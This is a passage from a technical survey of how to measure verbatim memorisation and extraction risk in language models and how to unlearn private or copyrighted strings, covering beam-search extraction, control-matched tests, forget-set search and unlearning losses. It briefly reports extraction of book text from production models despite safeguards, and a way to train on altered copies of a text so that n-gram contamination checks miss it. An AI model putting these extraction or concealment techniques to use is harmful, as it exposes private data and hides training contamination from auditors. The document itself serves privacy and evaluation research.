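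In March, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs much less computation. At each step, the algorithm extends each of 20 partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens and keeps the best 20 of the 800 results. At the last step it keeps all 800. The tester discards any that differ from the true suffix by more than five token insertions, deletions or replacements, and adds up the exact probabilities of the rest. The sum leaves out any near-copies that the search missed, so it is a lower bound on the true total. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

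The search works because a probable continuation consists mostly of the model's most probable token at each step. If a 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.001^(1/50), or about 0.87. Such a continuation can differ from the model's most probable token at no more than nine steps, so the search has a good chance of finding it.

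The researchers ran the method on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. For the probabilistic figures, they counted passages with a probability of at least 0.001.

| Method | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic extraction | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text from after the training cutoff. Allowing five edits is sensible for 50 tokens of prose but not for a short secret, because a telephone number with one wrong digit is a different number, and five edits could replace most of a seven-token string.

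### Comparing with text from outside the training data

A model may still continue a sequence correctly because the text is predictable. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran their test on 10,000 emails from a spam collection outside Pythia's training data. When they required a 90% chance of producing an email at least once in 500,000 attempts, the 2.8-billion-parameter model could produce 0.3% of the spam emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron ones. The gap suggests that predictability alone doesn't explain the Enron result, but spam differs from business correspondence, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would have completed unseen Enron emails.

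In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues turned this kind of check into a formal test called the matched comparison. They show why it is needed with a deliberately silly extraction method, which asks a model to repeat a passage word for word. OLMo 2 32B Instruct did so for 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of passages from outside the training data, so its high rate on training passages is not evidence of memorisation.

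More serious methods can have the same flaw. In 2024 Avi Schwarzschild and others proposed counting a sentence as memorised if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues used a slightly relaxed version of this test, and Llama 2 13B passed it for "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The model also passed for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but passing this test doesn't prove it.

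A matched comparison starts with a set of controls, texts known to be outside the training data that resemble the candidate in source, format and length. In the Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2, the controls were the 5,000 passages from after the training cutoff. The tester scores the candidate and the N controls in exactly the same way, for instance by the probability of the suffix, and computes a conformal p-value:

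p-value = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If three of 5,000 controls score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is 4/5,001, or 0.08%. If the candidate were also from outside the training data and had been selected in the same way as the controls, it would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 5,001 scores, so its probability of ranking in the top four would be 4/5,001. The calculation works for any distribution of scores. Exposure is calculated in almost the same way, with all the alternative canaries as controls. The canary's rank divided by R is a p-value, and exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of that p-value.

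The tester can also fix the false-positive rate in advance. For a rate of 0.1% with 5,000 controls, a candidate must rank in the top five, so the threshold it must exceed is the fifth-highest control score. The strictest possible test requires a candidate to beat every control and has a false-positive rate of 1/5,001, or about 0.02%, so a lower rate requires more controls.

The result depends on the choice of controls. Despite their dates, 12 of the 5,000 control passages contained older text that was probably in the training data. Some of them scored very high and pushed up the threshold, which hid memorisation. At the strictest setting, removing all 12 raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06%, after subtracting the expected false positives. Controls that are harder to predict than the candidate are a worse problem, because they make the threshold too low and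 lead to false claims of memorisation. For some texts a close match is impossible. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls.

The false-positive rate applies to each candidate separately. A tester who checks 5,000 strings from outside the training data with a false-positive rate of 0.1% should expect about five false alarms. A candidate that the test does not flag may still be memorised, and another prompt or score might reveal it.

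### Stored text and obtainable text

When the question concerns a single book, there is no larger population of passages to sample from. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues instead took the threshold from *The Secret of Secrets*, a more recent Dan Brown novel that the model had not seen. They removed quotations of older text from the newer book, found its highest-scoring 50-token passage and rounded the score up to the next power of ten. For Llama 3.1 70B, this gave a threshold probability of 10⁻²¹, and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scored above it, which is evidence of memorisation. Most of those passages were well above the threshold, since raising it by a factor of 100,000 still left 55.6% of the book above it.

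A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to obtain with 95% confidence. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a memorised passage extractable only if a user could realistically obtain it. With a budget of 100,000 queries, a passage needs a probability of at least about 0.00003. For exact text, 68.5% of the book was memorised, but only 12.3% was extractable. Allowing five edits raised the extractable share to 18.7%.

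Their budget counts random samples, but a more systematic attacker can do better. Using about as much compute as 20 samples per passage, beam search recovered exact text covering 10.4% of the book, including 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed. Safeguards in commercial systems don't always prevent extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained between 4% and 96% of the first Harry Potter novel from four production models.

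The same model showed almost no sign of having memorised Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, although the book was in its training data. Before unlearning, a developer should therefore record both the string's probability and how it compares with the controls. If unlearning lowered a passage's probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁵, nobody could obtain the passage by sampling with the same prompt, but its probability would still be a million times higher than a threshold of 10⁻²¹.

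### The problem with short strings

The results for OLMo 2 32B at ten and fifty tokens come from a wider comparison, in which Cooper and colleagues kept the same 50-token prefixes and varied the length of the suffix the model had to reproduce under greedy decoding.

| Suffix length in tokens | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor from non-training passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 58% |
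| 3 | about 32% | about 22% |
| 10 | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The true floor at fifty tokens is even lower, because the only control the model reproduced contained older text. A seven-token suffix falls between the second and third rows, so the model would complete between 2% and 22% of comparable strings from outside its training data.

False positives at these lengths are a problem for some published estimates. In a 2026 study of copyrighted books, Xinyue Liu and colleagues counted every matching run of five or more words as evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues object that the study had no controls from outside the training data, and that its prompts, which were detailed plot summaries, could have supplied some of the matching words. The books may still have been memorised, but the short matches can't be used to measure how much of their text was.

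Using probabilities instead of exact matches helps, but a short string still needs a very high probability to count as memorised. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a ten-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95, while a fifty-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. Because the threshold falls as suffixes get longer, a seven-token string from ordinary Wikipedia text would need a probability of at least about 0.95. At the same false-positive rate, 1.06% of the ten-token suffixes and 2.64% of the fifty-token ones counted as memorised, after subtracting the expected false positives.

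A private number is much harder to guess than the end of a typical Wikipedia sentence, so those controls set too strict a standard for it. It is better to rank the number among others of the same form by the probability the model assigns to each. A random seven-digit number is one of ten million possibilities, so it is very unlikely to rank first by chance.

Orla Venn's birthday is harder to test. There are only 366 possible dates, so even if "9 March" ranks first, the p-value is 1/366, or about 0.27%, which is too high for a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The model may also favour some dates for reasons unrelated to her, as in case C, where it produced 9 March without having memorised anything. A tester can check for this by putting invented names into the same sentence. If the model gives 9 March for every name, its answer for Orla Venn is no evidence of memorisation. If it gives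 that date only for her, the evidence of memorisation is stronger, though a firmer answer would require shadow models trained with and without the sentence.

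## Deciding which text has to be removed

A person who asks a developer to remove a string usually has one page in mind, but the model may have learned the string from many. Unlearning methods need a forget set, a list of training passages, so someone has to decide which passages count as the string. Exact copies are easy to find, but it is harder to decide whether to include a copy with one word changed, a quotation of half the string, or an older text that happens to share its wording.

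### Copies, near-copies and fragments

Song lyrics can spread widely through a training corpus. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched a corpus used to train the open OLMo 3 models for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching passages in at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics sites, the song's words appeared in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a sandwich review. Five-word sequences from the corpus covered 94.2% of the lyrics, while 25-word sequences covered only 56.4%.

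A text can overlap with the corpus because it quotes an older source. The Weeknd's song "Red Terror" came out after the corpus's cutoff date, but seven-word runs from the corpus covered about 20% of its lyrics because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A developer who deleted every match from the corpus would therefore delete the poem.

Near-copies matter because a model learns from all of them together. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial 100-token sequences into books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They measured memorisation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training sequence looks more like training data than a randomly chosen sequence from outside it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

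| What the training data contained | AUC |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy and nine with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| One exact copy and nine with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |

Nine copies with four changes each therefore produced about nine-tenths of the increase that nine exact copies did. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the group's later work, near-copies with 10% of their content changed had 60% to 80% of the effect of exact ones.

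The usual deduplication of training data misses many of these near-copies. Developers often delete repeated runs of 50 or more tokens, but a 100-token passage with four evenly spaced changes shares no run that long with the original. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences in The Pile, the public dataset used to train Pythia, had at least one near-copy that differed by no more than four token changes.

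Even a translation may act as a copy of the original text. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents with the same meaning behave more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. If that holds generally, searching by wording will miss more of the relevant text when the model is stronger.

### When a text counts as part of the data

Most searches of training data rely on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Liu and colleagues call a text an n-gram member of a dataset if at least one of its n-grams also occurs in one of the dataset's documents. A text of L tokens contains L − n + 1 n-grams if n ≤ L. Lowering n makes it easier for a text to count as a member, because shorter runs are more likely to match.

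Suppose a developer deletes "Orla Venn was born on 9 March", and these two sentences remain in the data:

- "Orla Venn, born on 9 March, plays the cello."
- "Tom Reed was born on 9 May."

If each word, number and comma is one token, the longest run that the deleted sentence shares with the cello sentence is four tokens ("born on 9 March"). The longest run it shares with the sentence about Tom Reed is also four tokens ("was born on 9").

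| Choice of n | Match with the cello sentence? | Match with the Tom Reed sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 or 7 | No | No |
| 2, 3 or 4 | Yes | Yes |

At n = 5, the deleted sentence is no longer a member, although another page still gives Orla Venn's birthday. At n = 4, the search finds that page but also flags a harmless sentence about someone else. No value of n finds the page without flagging the harmless sentence. Larger values are useless for a string this short. The developers of Llama 3 used 8-token overlaps to look for test questions in their training data, but a seven-token string has no 8-grams.

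Faster search methods have the same weakness. In the conference slides *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) points out that MinHash, a common technique for finding near-duplicate documents, also compares n-grams. Comparing texts by meaning would avoid this but would take too much computation for trillions of tokens.

### Deleting sequences and training again

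In Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment, the share of deleted sequences that the new models could still complete depended heavily on the filter. The researchers first trained GPT-2-style models of roughly 0.3 to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected the cases where greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. This yielded 76,648 sequences for the smallest model and 175,813 for the largest.

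Next, they slid a 50-token window over the training data, deleted every window that shared an n-gram with any collected sequence, and trained a new model on what was left. At n = 50 this deletes only exact copies. The table gives the results for the model with 1.6 billion parameters.

| n used for filtering | Training data deleted | Collected sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05% | 40.1% |
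| 20 | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 31% | 1.1% |

The other models gave similar results. They still completed 40% to 48% of the sequences after exact filtering, and 1.0% to 1.8% after filtering at n = 5.

The last step in the table, from n = 10 to n = 5, deleted another 29% of the training data to prevent 1.5% of the completions. The filter covered about 150,000 sequences, so filtering for a single string would delete far less, but even one string can contain a common 5-gram. For example, Orla Venn's sentence contains the 5-gram "was born on 9 March", which probably also occurs in the biographies of many other people with the same birthday.

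To find out why some completions survived, the researchers picked two for each of n = 50, 20 and 10 and searched the data for passages fewer than 20 token edits away. They found such passages for all six. One completion quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages quoted with different punctuation or a different introduction. Many other surviving completions came from templates. For example, a genealogy site repeats the same questions for every surname, so the changing name prevents any 50-token match but leaves long stretches of identical text.

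At n = 5, most of the sampled survivors were predictable patterns, such as multiplication tables, the alphabet and lists of consecutive dates. One was a list of US presidents with their terms of office, which the model could presumably have learned from many differently worded pages.

Six sequences are a small sample, and the search for neighbours did not cover the strictest filter, but a broader check supports the same explanation. As the filter became stricter, models trained on other data could complete a growing share of the surviving sequences, which suggests that more of them were generally predictable. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had produced a deleted text by any means more creative than copying that text's neighbours or continuing a pattern.

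### Learning a text from altered copies

Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, teaching a model a text without training it on any of the text's n-grams. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on altered copies of recent texts, each about 250 tokens long. One text was part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. The alterations broke up every long run of tokens, but different copies preserved different parts of the text.

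Many of the models learned to reproduce the original, which was defined as a match of more than 90%. Larger models generally did better. With one kind of alteration, even the smallest model reproduced its target exactly after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random. Training on separate short excerpts mostly failed.

Goldfish loss leaves selected tokens out of training, but if it leaves out different tokens in near-copies of a passage, a model can still learn the whole passage from those copies.

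The experiment required up to 2,000 altered copies of the target text, and that many are unlikely to arise by accident. Liu and colleagues failed to produce the effect with naturally occurring data. The main risk is that a dishonest developer could train on a text, such as a set of test questions, in a form that an n-gram search would not find.

### The dispute over near-copies

Cooper and colleagues base their objection to the experiment on a different definition of membership, which uses edit distance. A text is a member at tolerance ε if the training data contain a passage of the same length that differs from it by at most ε edits. "Orla Venn, born on 9 March" is one edit away from the deleted sentence, because replacing the comma with "was" makes them identical. "Tom Reed was born on 9 May" is three edits away. A tolerance of one or two therefore separates the sentences that no choice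 of n could separate.

Edit distance also misclassifies some text. If the sentence to be removed is "Orla Venn was born on 9 March" and the threshold allows one edit, "Orla Venn was born on 8 March" counts as a copy even though the date is wrong. The threshold also misses "Venn's birthday is 9 March", which reveals the correct date in different words.

Liu and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates by this standard. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a retrained model that completes a passage from the Constitution has probably memorised it from the remaining copies. They also argue that predictable completions do not invalidate a properly calibrated extraction test. A model can complete a multiplication table whether or not it trained on that page, so the table would not count as memorised in a well-matched comparison.

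The two groups agree on most of the facts. Liu and colleagues also attribute the surviving completions to near-copies and patterns. In an early draft of their paper, reproduced in Liu's slides, they call completion strong evidence that a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues are right that the retraining experiment doesn't undermine calibrated extraction.

But their definition also requires choosing how many edits a neighbour can have. The search for neighbours allowed up to 19 edits in 50 tokens, whereas Cooper and colleagues allow only five when they measure near-verbatim extraction. With a limit of five, some of the neighbours that helped a model complete a deleted sequence would probably count as different texts.

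The fine-tuning experiment is also harder to explain away. A copy with half its tokens replaced is not a near-duplicate by any reasonable standard, yet a calibrated test would probably report the target text as memorised. That would be correct in the sense that the model learned the text in training, but wrong if taken to mean that the text or a close copy was in the data. The test's false-positive rate does not limit this error, because it applies only to texts selected in the same way as the controls, and an adversary chose this one.

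### Choosing the search and the standard of comparison

A developer should choose the overlap length and the rule for near-copies before unlearning begins. Someone who chooses them later can adjust them until the data look clean. Liu and colleagues' filter removed every sequence by the exact-match standard, but the new model could still complete 40% of them.

For a short secret, it is usually best to search for the part that identifies it, such as the digits of a telephone number or a name close to a date. The search should ignore capitalisation, spaces and punctuation, since changing the capitalisation of a sentence can change nearly all its tokens. For longer passages, a developer can use short n-grams to collect candidates and edit distance to sort them. Someone still has to read the doubtful cases, because neither measure accounts for which words contain the private information.

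A wider search does not guarantee a better result. Jha and colleagues tested requests to stop models reproducing 50 songs or books without affecting other works. They built the forget sets with a keyword search and gave the same sets to several unlearning methods. On average across three models, one method reduced the number of extractable passages from the requested works by 98.2%, and another by only 10.5%. The more effective method also reduced the number from other works by 83.5%.

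Even a perfect search would not have prevented the damage, which was no smaller when the researchers skipped the search and used the requested texts themselves as the forget set. In tests of one method on six models, the number of extractable passages fell by 99.4% in the requested works and by 86.3% in the others. Jha and colleagues suspect that the works share supporting text in the training data. The methods may also weaken verbatim recall in general, which would fit the evidence that memorised strings depend on shared components.

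The result of unlearning should be compared with what a model retrained without the forget set would complete, which is often more than zero. Before unlearning, Liu and colleagues' model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 sequences. A perfectly unlearned version would still complete about 60,700 of them if the forget set contained only exact copies, and about 1,650 if it contained everything that matched at n = 5. An unlearned model that completed none could reveal the removed sequences, as with Orla Venn's suspiciously improbable birthday. A developer may still want zero completions, for instance to comply with a court order, but that is a goal of suppression rather than unlearning.

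Retraining a large model to obtain this baseline would defeat the purpose of inexact unlearning. A model trained on other data is an easier substitute. If it also completes the string, the same completion from the unlearned model is weak evidence of failure. But this comparison can't account for near-copies that occur only in the developer's data. Retraining a small model on the filtered data would include their effect, and the share of completions that survived filtering varied little between models of 0.3 and 2.8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether that share stays as stable in much larger models, which may be better at piecing a text together from fragments.

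## Unlearning a sequence

Unlearning a sequence usually means a short training run. The developer chooses a loss that falls as the text to be forgotten becomes less probable, decides which tokens it covers, mixes in some text that the model should keep, and stops after a few passes over the data. Ideally, the result matches a model retrained without the sequence. For Orla Venn's birthday in case A, the probability of "9 March" should fall from 0.95 to 0.003 and stay there. In practice, the developer rarely knows the retrained model's probability, and the standard losses keep pushing the probability below that value.

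### From replaced digits to gradient ascent

In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) removed telephone numbers from a small model that predicted *Alice in Wonderland* one character at a time. Before training, they had added many copies of a sentence in which Alice gives her number to the text. To unlearn a 15-digit number, they replaced its digits with a phrase of the same length, such as "under the mouse". The faster of their two methods then made a single update that lowered the loss on the altered sentence and raised it on the original.

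The number's estimated exposure fell from 109 to almost zero. The true maximum for 15 digits is about 50, so 109 is an overestimate, but the original model did complete the sentence with the number. After an update with the slower method, the model continued in the style of the novel, with "My telephone number is the book!" The faster method took about a thousandth as long as retraining. Fine-tuning left average exposures of 31 to 57.

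In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) dropped the replacement text and raised the loss on the original text, a method called gradient ascent. They unlearned 32 sequences of 200 tokens at a time from GPT-Neo models, stopping when the models predicted the sequences no better than unseen text. The share of tokens that the 2.7-billion-parameter model predicted correctly fell from 93.4% to 31.0% after about 11 passes, while its average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The 125-million-parameter model fared much worse, and its score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6.

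### Three loss functions

Let q(y | x) be the probability that the current model gives to a suffix y after a prefix x, and q₀(y | x) the probability that the original model gave it. Gradient ascent (GA) minimises

L_GA = average over the forget set of log q(y | x)

Gradient ascent with descent on retained data (GA+GDR) minimises

L_GA + λ × (average over the retain set of −log q(y | x))

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises

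L_NPO = (2/β) × (average over the forget set of log(1 + (q(y | x) / q₀(y | x))^β))

GA reverses ordinary training, so it lowers a correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p. This push is weakest when the model has firmly memorised the token and strongest once the token is forgotten. For "9 March", the push is 0.05 at the start and 0.997 at the point where GA should stop. After that, the push stays close to 1, and the loss has no lower limit.

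GA+GDR adds ordinary training on retained text, weighted by λ. The added term doesn't contain the forgotten string, so it does little to limit how far the string's probability falls. It mainly repairs the damage GA does to the model's predictions on other text.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow down as unlearning proceeds. They adapted a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, keeping only the rejected answer. NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent (GA) gradient for each sequence by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = q/q₀ is the sequence's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. This multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the sequence becomes less probable. As β approaches 0, NPO turns into GA.

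The table shows a seven-token string whose tokens each start with a probability of 0.9, assuming that the updates lower all seven scores equally and do not change the scores of other tokens.

| Total drop in each score | Probability per token | Probability of the string | Push under GA | Push under NPO, β = 0.1 | Push under NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
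| 3 | 0.31 | 0.00027 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.0008 |
| 6 | 0.022 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.98 | 0.13 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

With β = 1, the update has almost stopped by the time the string's probability is 1 in 3,700, which is much too early for a random seven-digit number that a retrained model would produce about once in ten million tries. With β = 0.1, NPO can instead push the probability too low. The multiplier is still 0.72 when the probability of "9 March" reaches 0.003. Both problems occur because NPO slows down according to how far the probability has fallen and doesn't account for the probability a retrained model would assign.

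Even so, NPO is more stable than GA. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified classifier, GA moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and tried to make it unlearn some of them. When there were two authors to unlearn, GA came closest to a retrained model at the sixth step and then quickly got worse, with or without retained data. When there were twenty, only NPO combined with retained data kept the model useful while passing a statistical test of similarity to a retrained model. The test compares whole distributions of scores, so individual answers could still stand out.

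Retained data also helped with unlearning. Similarity to the retrained model improved as the weight on retained data rose from 0 to 2, perhaps because the model kept the form of an answer while losing the facts. Similarity fell again when the weight reached 5. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) later applied both GA+GDR and NPO to very short strings, using 7-grams from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

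Some newer losses specify more explicitly what the probability should be after unlearning. SimNPO, which Jha and colleagues tested, does not use the original model. It uses the average loss per token, and its gradient shrinks once that average passes a chosen level. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) sets the correct token's probability to zero and scales up the others in proportion. UNDIAL, which Jha and colleagues also tested, trains the model to match a copy of itself in which the correct token's score is lower by a fixed amount. For "9 March", the right amount would be about 8.75, equal to the rise during training.

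### Training only on the suffix

Jang and colleagues applied GA to every token in a sequence. For a short secret, this wastes much of the update and does avoidable damage. Few sentences begin with "Orla", so a model might give that word a probability of 0.0001 at the start of a sentence even if it has memorised what follows. GA then pushes the word's score down with a force of almost 1, but pushes the memorised date's score down with a force of only 0.05. As the run continues, GA also makes ordinary wording such as "was born on" less probable, which can affect other biographies.

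Training only on the suffix avoids most of this. The model still reads the whole sentence, but the loss covers only "9 March". The prefix "Orla Venn was born on" has to stay in the input, because training on "9 March" alone would make the date less probable as anyone's birthday. Some of the change will still spread to other strings, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. The retain set should therefore include similar sentences, such as the one giving Tom Reed's birthday.

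Recent methods select individual tokens to unlearn within a sequence. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) marks "forget positions" in each sequence, such as the answer to a question. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning*, raise the loss on private tokens while training normally on the words around them. They tested this on a version of Pythia 1.4B that they had trained on personal records, each repeated 10 to 100 times. Exact reconstruction of the records fell from 21.4% to zero. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose only from 7.02 to 7.23.

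Their method doesn't need the original records, because a second model generates substitutes from the first one's output probabilities. However, they built the prompts for this step from the records' sentence templates, which a developer without the training data might not have.

For a longer secret, the loss should cover every token, each conditioned on the true tokens before it. Suppose a model gives each of a secret's seven tokens a probability of 0.9, and unlearning lowers only the first, to 0.01. The probability of the whole string falls from 0.48 to about 0.005, but someone who adds the first token to the prompt can still get the other six with a probability of 0.53. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) uses similar conditioning to suppress names. It always blocks a name's first token, but blocks later tokens only after the earlier ones have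 appeared, so the model can still use those later tokens elsewhere.

### Strongly and weakly memorised sequences

Developers usually unlearn many sequences together and average their gradients. Weakly memorised sequences dominate this average at first, which makes the most strongly memorised ones harder to unlearn. For example, a token with a probability of 0.6 gets a gradient of 0.4 on its logit, while a token at 0.99 gets only 0.01. NPO doesn't correct this at the start, when its multiplier is 1 for every sequence, but the multiplier later shrinks for sequences whose probability has already fallen. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that, for classifiers, the direction of the average gradient may not be the best one for any single example.

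Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, used gradient ascent to unlearn 32 sequences from GPT-Neo. They stopped when the model correctly predicted no more than 33% of the tokens on average, the usual level for unseen text. The model still correctly predicted more than 60% of the tokens in five of the sequences, and less than 10% in eight others.

The paper's alternative, selective gradient ascent, rescores every sequence after each pass and updates the model only on those above an upper limit. If none is above the limit but the average is still too high, it continues with the few most memorised sequences. With 16 sequences and the 2.7-billion-parameter model, ordinary gradient ascent left an average of 7.0 sequences outside the 15% to 60% range, while the selective version left 0.8. The selective run took 30 minutes instead of 22. The method is a clear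 improvement, but it has no step that raises a sequence's probability again after it has fallen too far.

Splitting the forget set into groups can also help. When Jang and colleagues unlearned 128 sequences at once, the models' general performance dropped substantially. Unlearning the same sequences in four successive groups of 32 did almost no damage, and the later groups took fewer steps to unlearn. Jang and colleagues suggest that unlearning generalises from one group to the next. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) also found that loss rises on samples not yet unlearned, but treats this as unintended damage. A developer can check which explanation fits by measuring the loss on similar text in the retain set.

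### Random strings and ordinary prose

The effect of unlearning depends on the kind of text as well as on how firmly the model has memorised it. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained a translation model with 220 million parameters on English and German sentences. They added extra sentence pairs of the same kind, as well as canaries made of ten random letters and digits, which were out of distribution (unlike the rest of the data). Each set contained 512 examples, which appeared 1, 10 or 100 times in training. They then applied GA to one set at a time.

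After one pass of 16 steps, the model still gave the canaries a higher probability than new random strings, but translation quality had hardly changed. The ordinary sentences reached the lowest possible exposure within 16 steps, and translation quality fell quickly. Out-of-distribution text therefore took longer to unlearn but had a better trade-off between forgetting and general performance.

The product of two strings' gradients determines how training on one affects the other. Gradient ascent reverses this effect, so unlearning a string harms any text that training on it would have helped. An ordinary sentence has much more in common with other text than a random string does, so unlearning it does more harm. Baluta and colleagues found that unlearning sentences seen 100 times also lowered the exposure of similar sentences seen once. The exposure of similar sentences from outside the training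 data barely changed, so the damage was mainly to what the model had memorised.

The experiment used one small model, but Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-Neo 1.3B. Unlearning eight emails lowered average benchmark accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while unlearning eight passages from patents lowered it by 4.5. A developer should expect a private number to need more steps than a paragraph of prose, and should check the retained text more closely when removing the paragraph.

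### How unlearning fails

Stopping too early leaves some sequences intact, even if average memorisation looks low enough. No fixed number of steps prevents this. Jang and colleagues unlearned ten sequences in separate runs, which ended at different times, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best stopping point for gradient ascent. It is safer to measure the memorisation of each sequence every few steps and drop the sequence from the loss once it reaches the level of comparable text from outside the training data. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) builds such a check into the method. At each position it compares the true token with the model's most probable alternatives, and it uses this comparison for both the loss and the stopping rule.

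Too many unlearning steps produce an abnormally high loss on the forgotten text. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025), some GA-based runs ended with a perplexity of about 10⁹⁰ on that text, which corresponds to an average loss of about 208 per token. A model that guessed at random from 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. Some NPO-based runs reached a perplexity of nearly 10²², so slowing the process did not prevent the problem. Such a high loss reveals that the developer tried to remove the text. Baluta and colleagues found that stopping sooner brought the perplexities of the forgotten sentences closer to those in a model never trained on them.

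Unlearning can also damage a model's fluency. Under GA, Zhang and colleagues' models eventually produced gibberish. In a milder example from Jang and colleagues, a model that had recited a publisher's list of addresses instead produced remarks about "level one" and "level two" after unlearning. Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss this damage. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, average accuracy on classification tasks went from 49.8% to 49.7%, while the dialogue score fell from 11.5 to 8.5. Developers therefore need to test the text a model writes as well as its multiple-choice answers.

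Damage to retained text is easiest to see when the same measure covers both the forget set and the retain set. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports extraction strength, which is higher when a model needs less of an answer to complete the rest. The figures below are for Llama 3.2 1B after unlearning 5% of TOFU.

| Method | Forgotten answers | Retained answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.737 |
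| GA+GDR | 0.178 | 0.620 |
| NPO | 0.100 | 0.644 |
| SimNPO | 0.121 | 0.689 |
| JensUn, another recent method | 0.047 | 0.208 |

NPO did better than GA+GDR on both counts. JensUn removed the most text from the forget set, but it also removed most of what the model should have kept, so a low score on the forget set can reflect general damage to the model.

### Removing weights or correcting the output

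Some methods avoid gradient ascent. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) compared seventeen ways of reducing memorisation. Three changed the original training, three used fine-tuning, and eleven were unlearning methods that switch off selected neurons or weights. The best, BalancedSubnet, searches for weights that the model needs for reproducing the memorised sequences but not for other text, and sets them to zero.

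| Model and method | Sequences still reproduced | Perplexity on other text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, original | 53.5% | 21.98 | – |
| Pythia 2.8B, BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | 23.02 | 89 seconds |
| Pythia 2.8B, Greedy | 4.4% | 32.35 | about 2 hours |
| Pythia 6.9B, original | 89.3% | 19.46 | – |
| Pythia 6.9B, BalancedSubnet | 6.5% | 22.73 | 233 seconds |

Greedy, an older method that removes weights one after another, did more damage to other text than BalancedSubnet. Sakarvadia and colleagues describe BalancedSubnet as precise, but it raised the larger model's perplexity by 17%. Because it targeted all the memorised sequences together, the result provides little evidence about whether it can remove one string while leaving other memorised strings alone. The comparison did not include GA or NPO.

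Fine-tuning worked better here than it did for Warnecke and colleagues. On a small language model with altered sequences in its training data, fine-tuning on all the other data eliminated verbatim recall and improved perplexity, but took about 40 times as long as BalancedSubnet. The two studies used different models and kinds of memorised text, so fine-tuning may still fail on a heavily repeated number.

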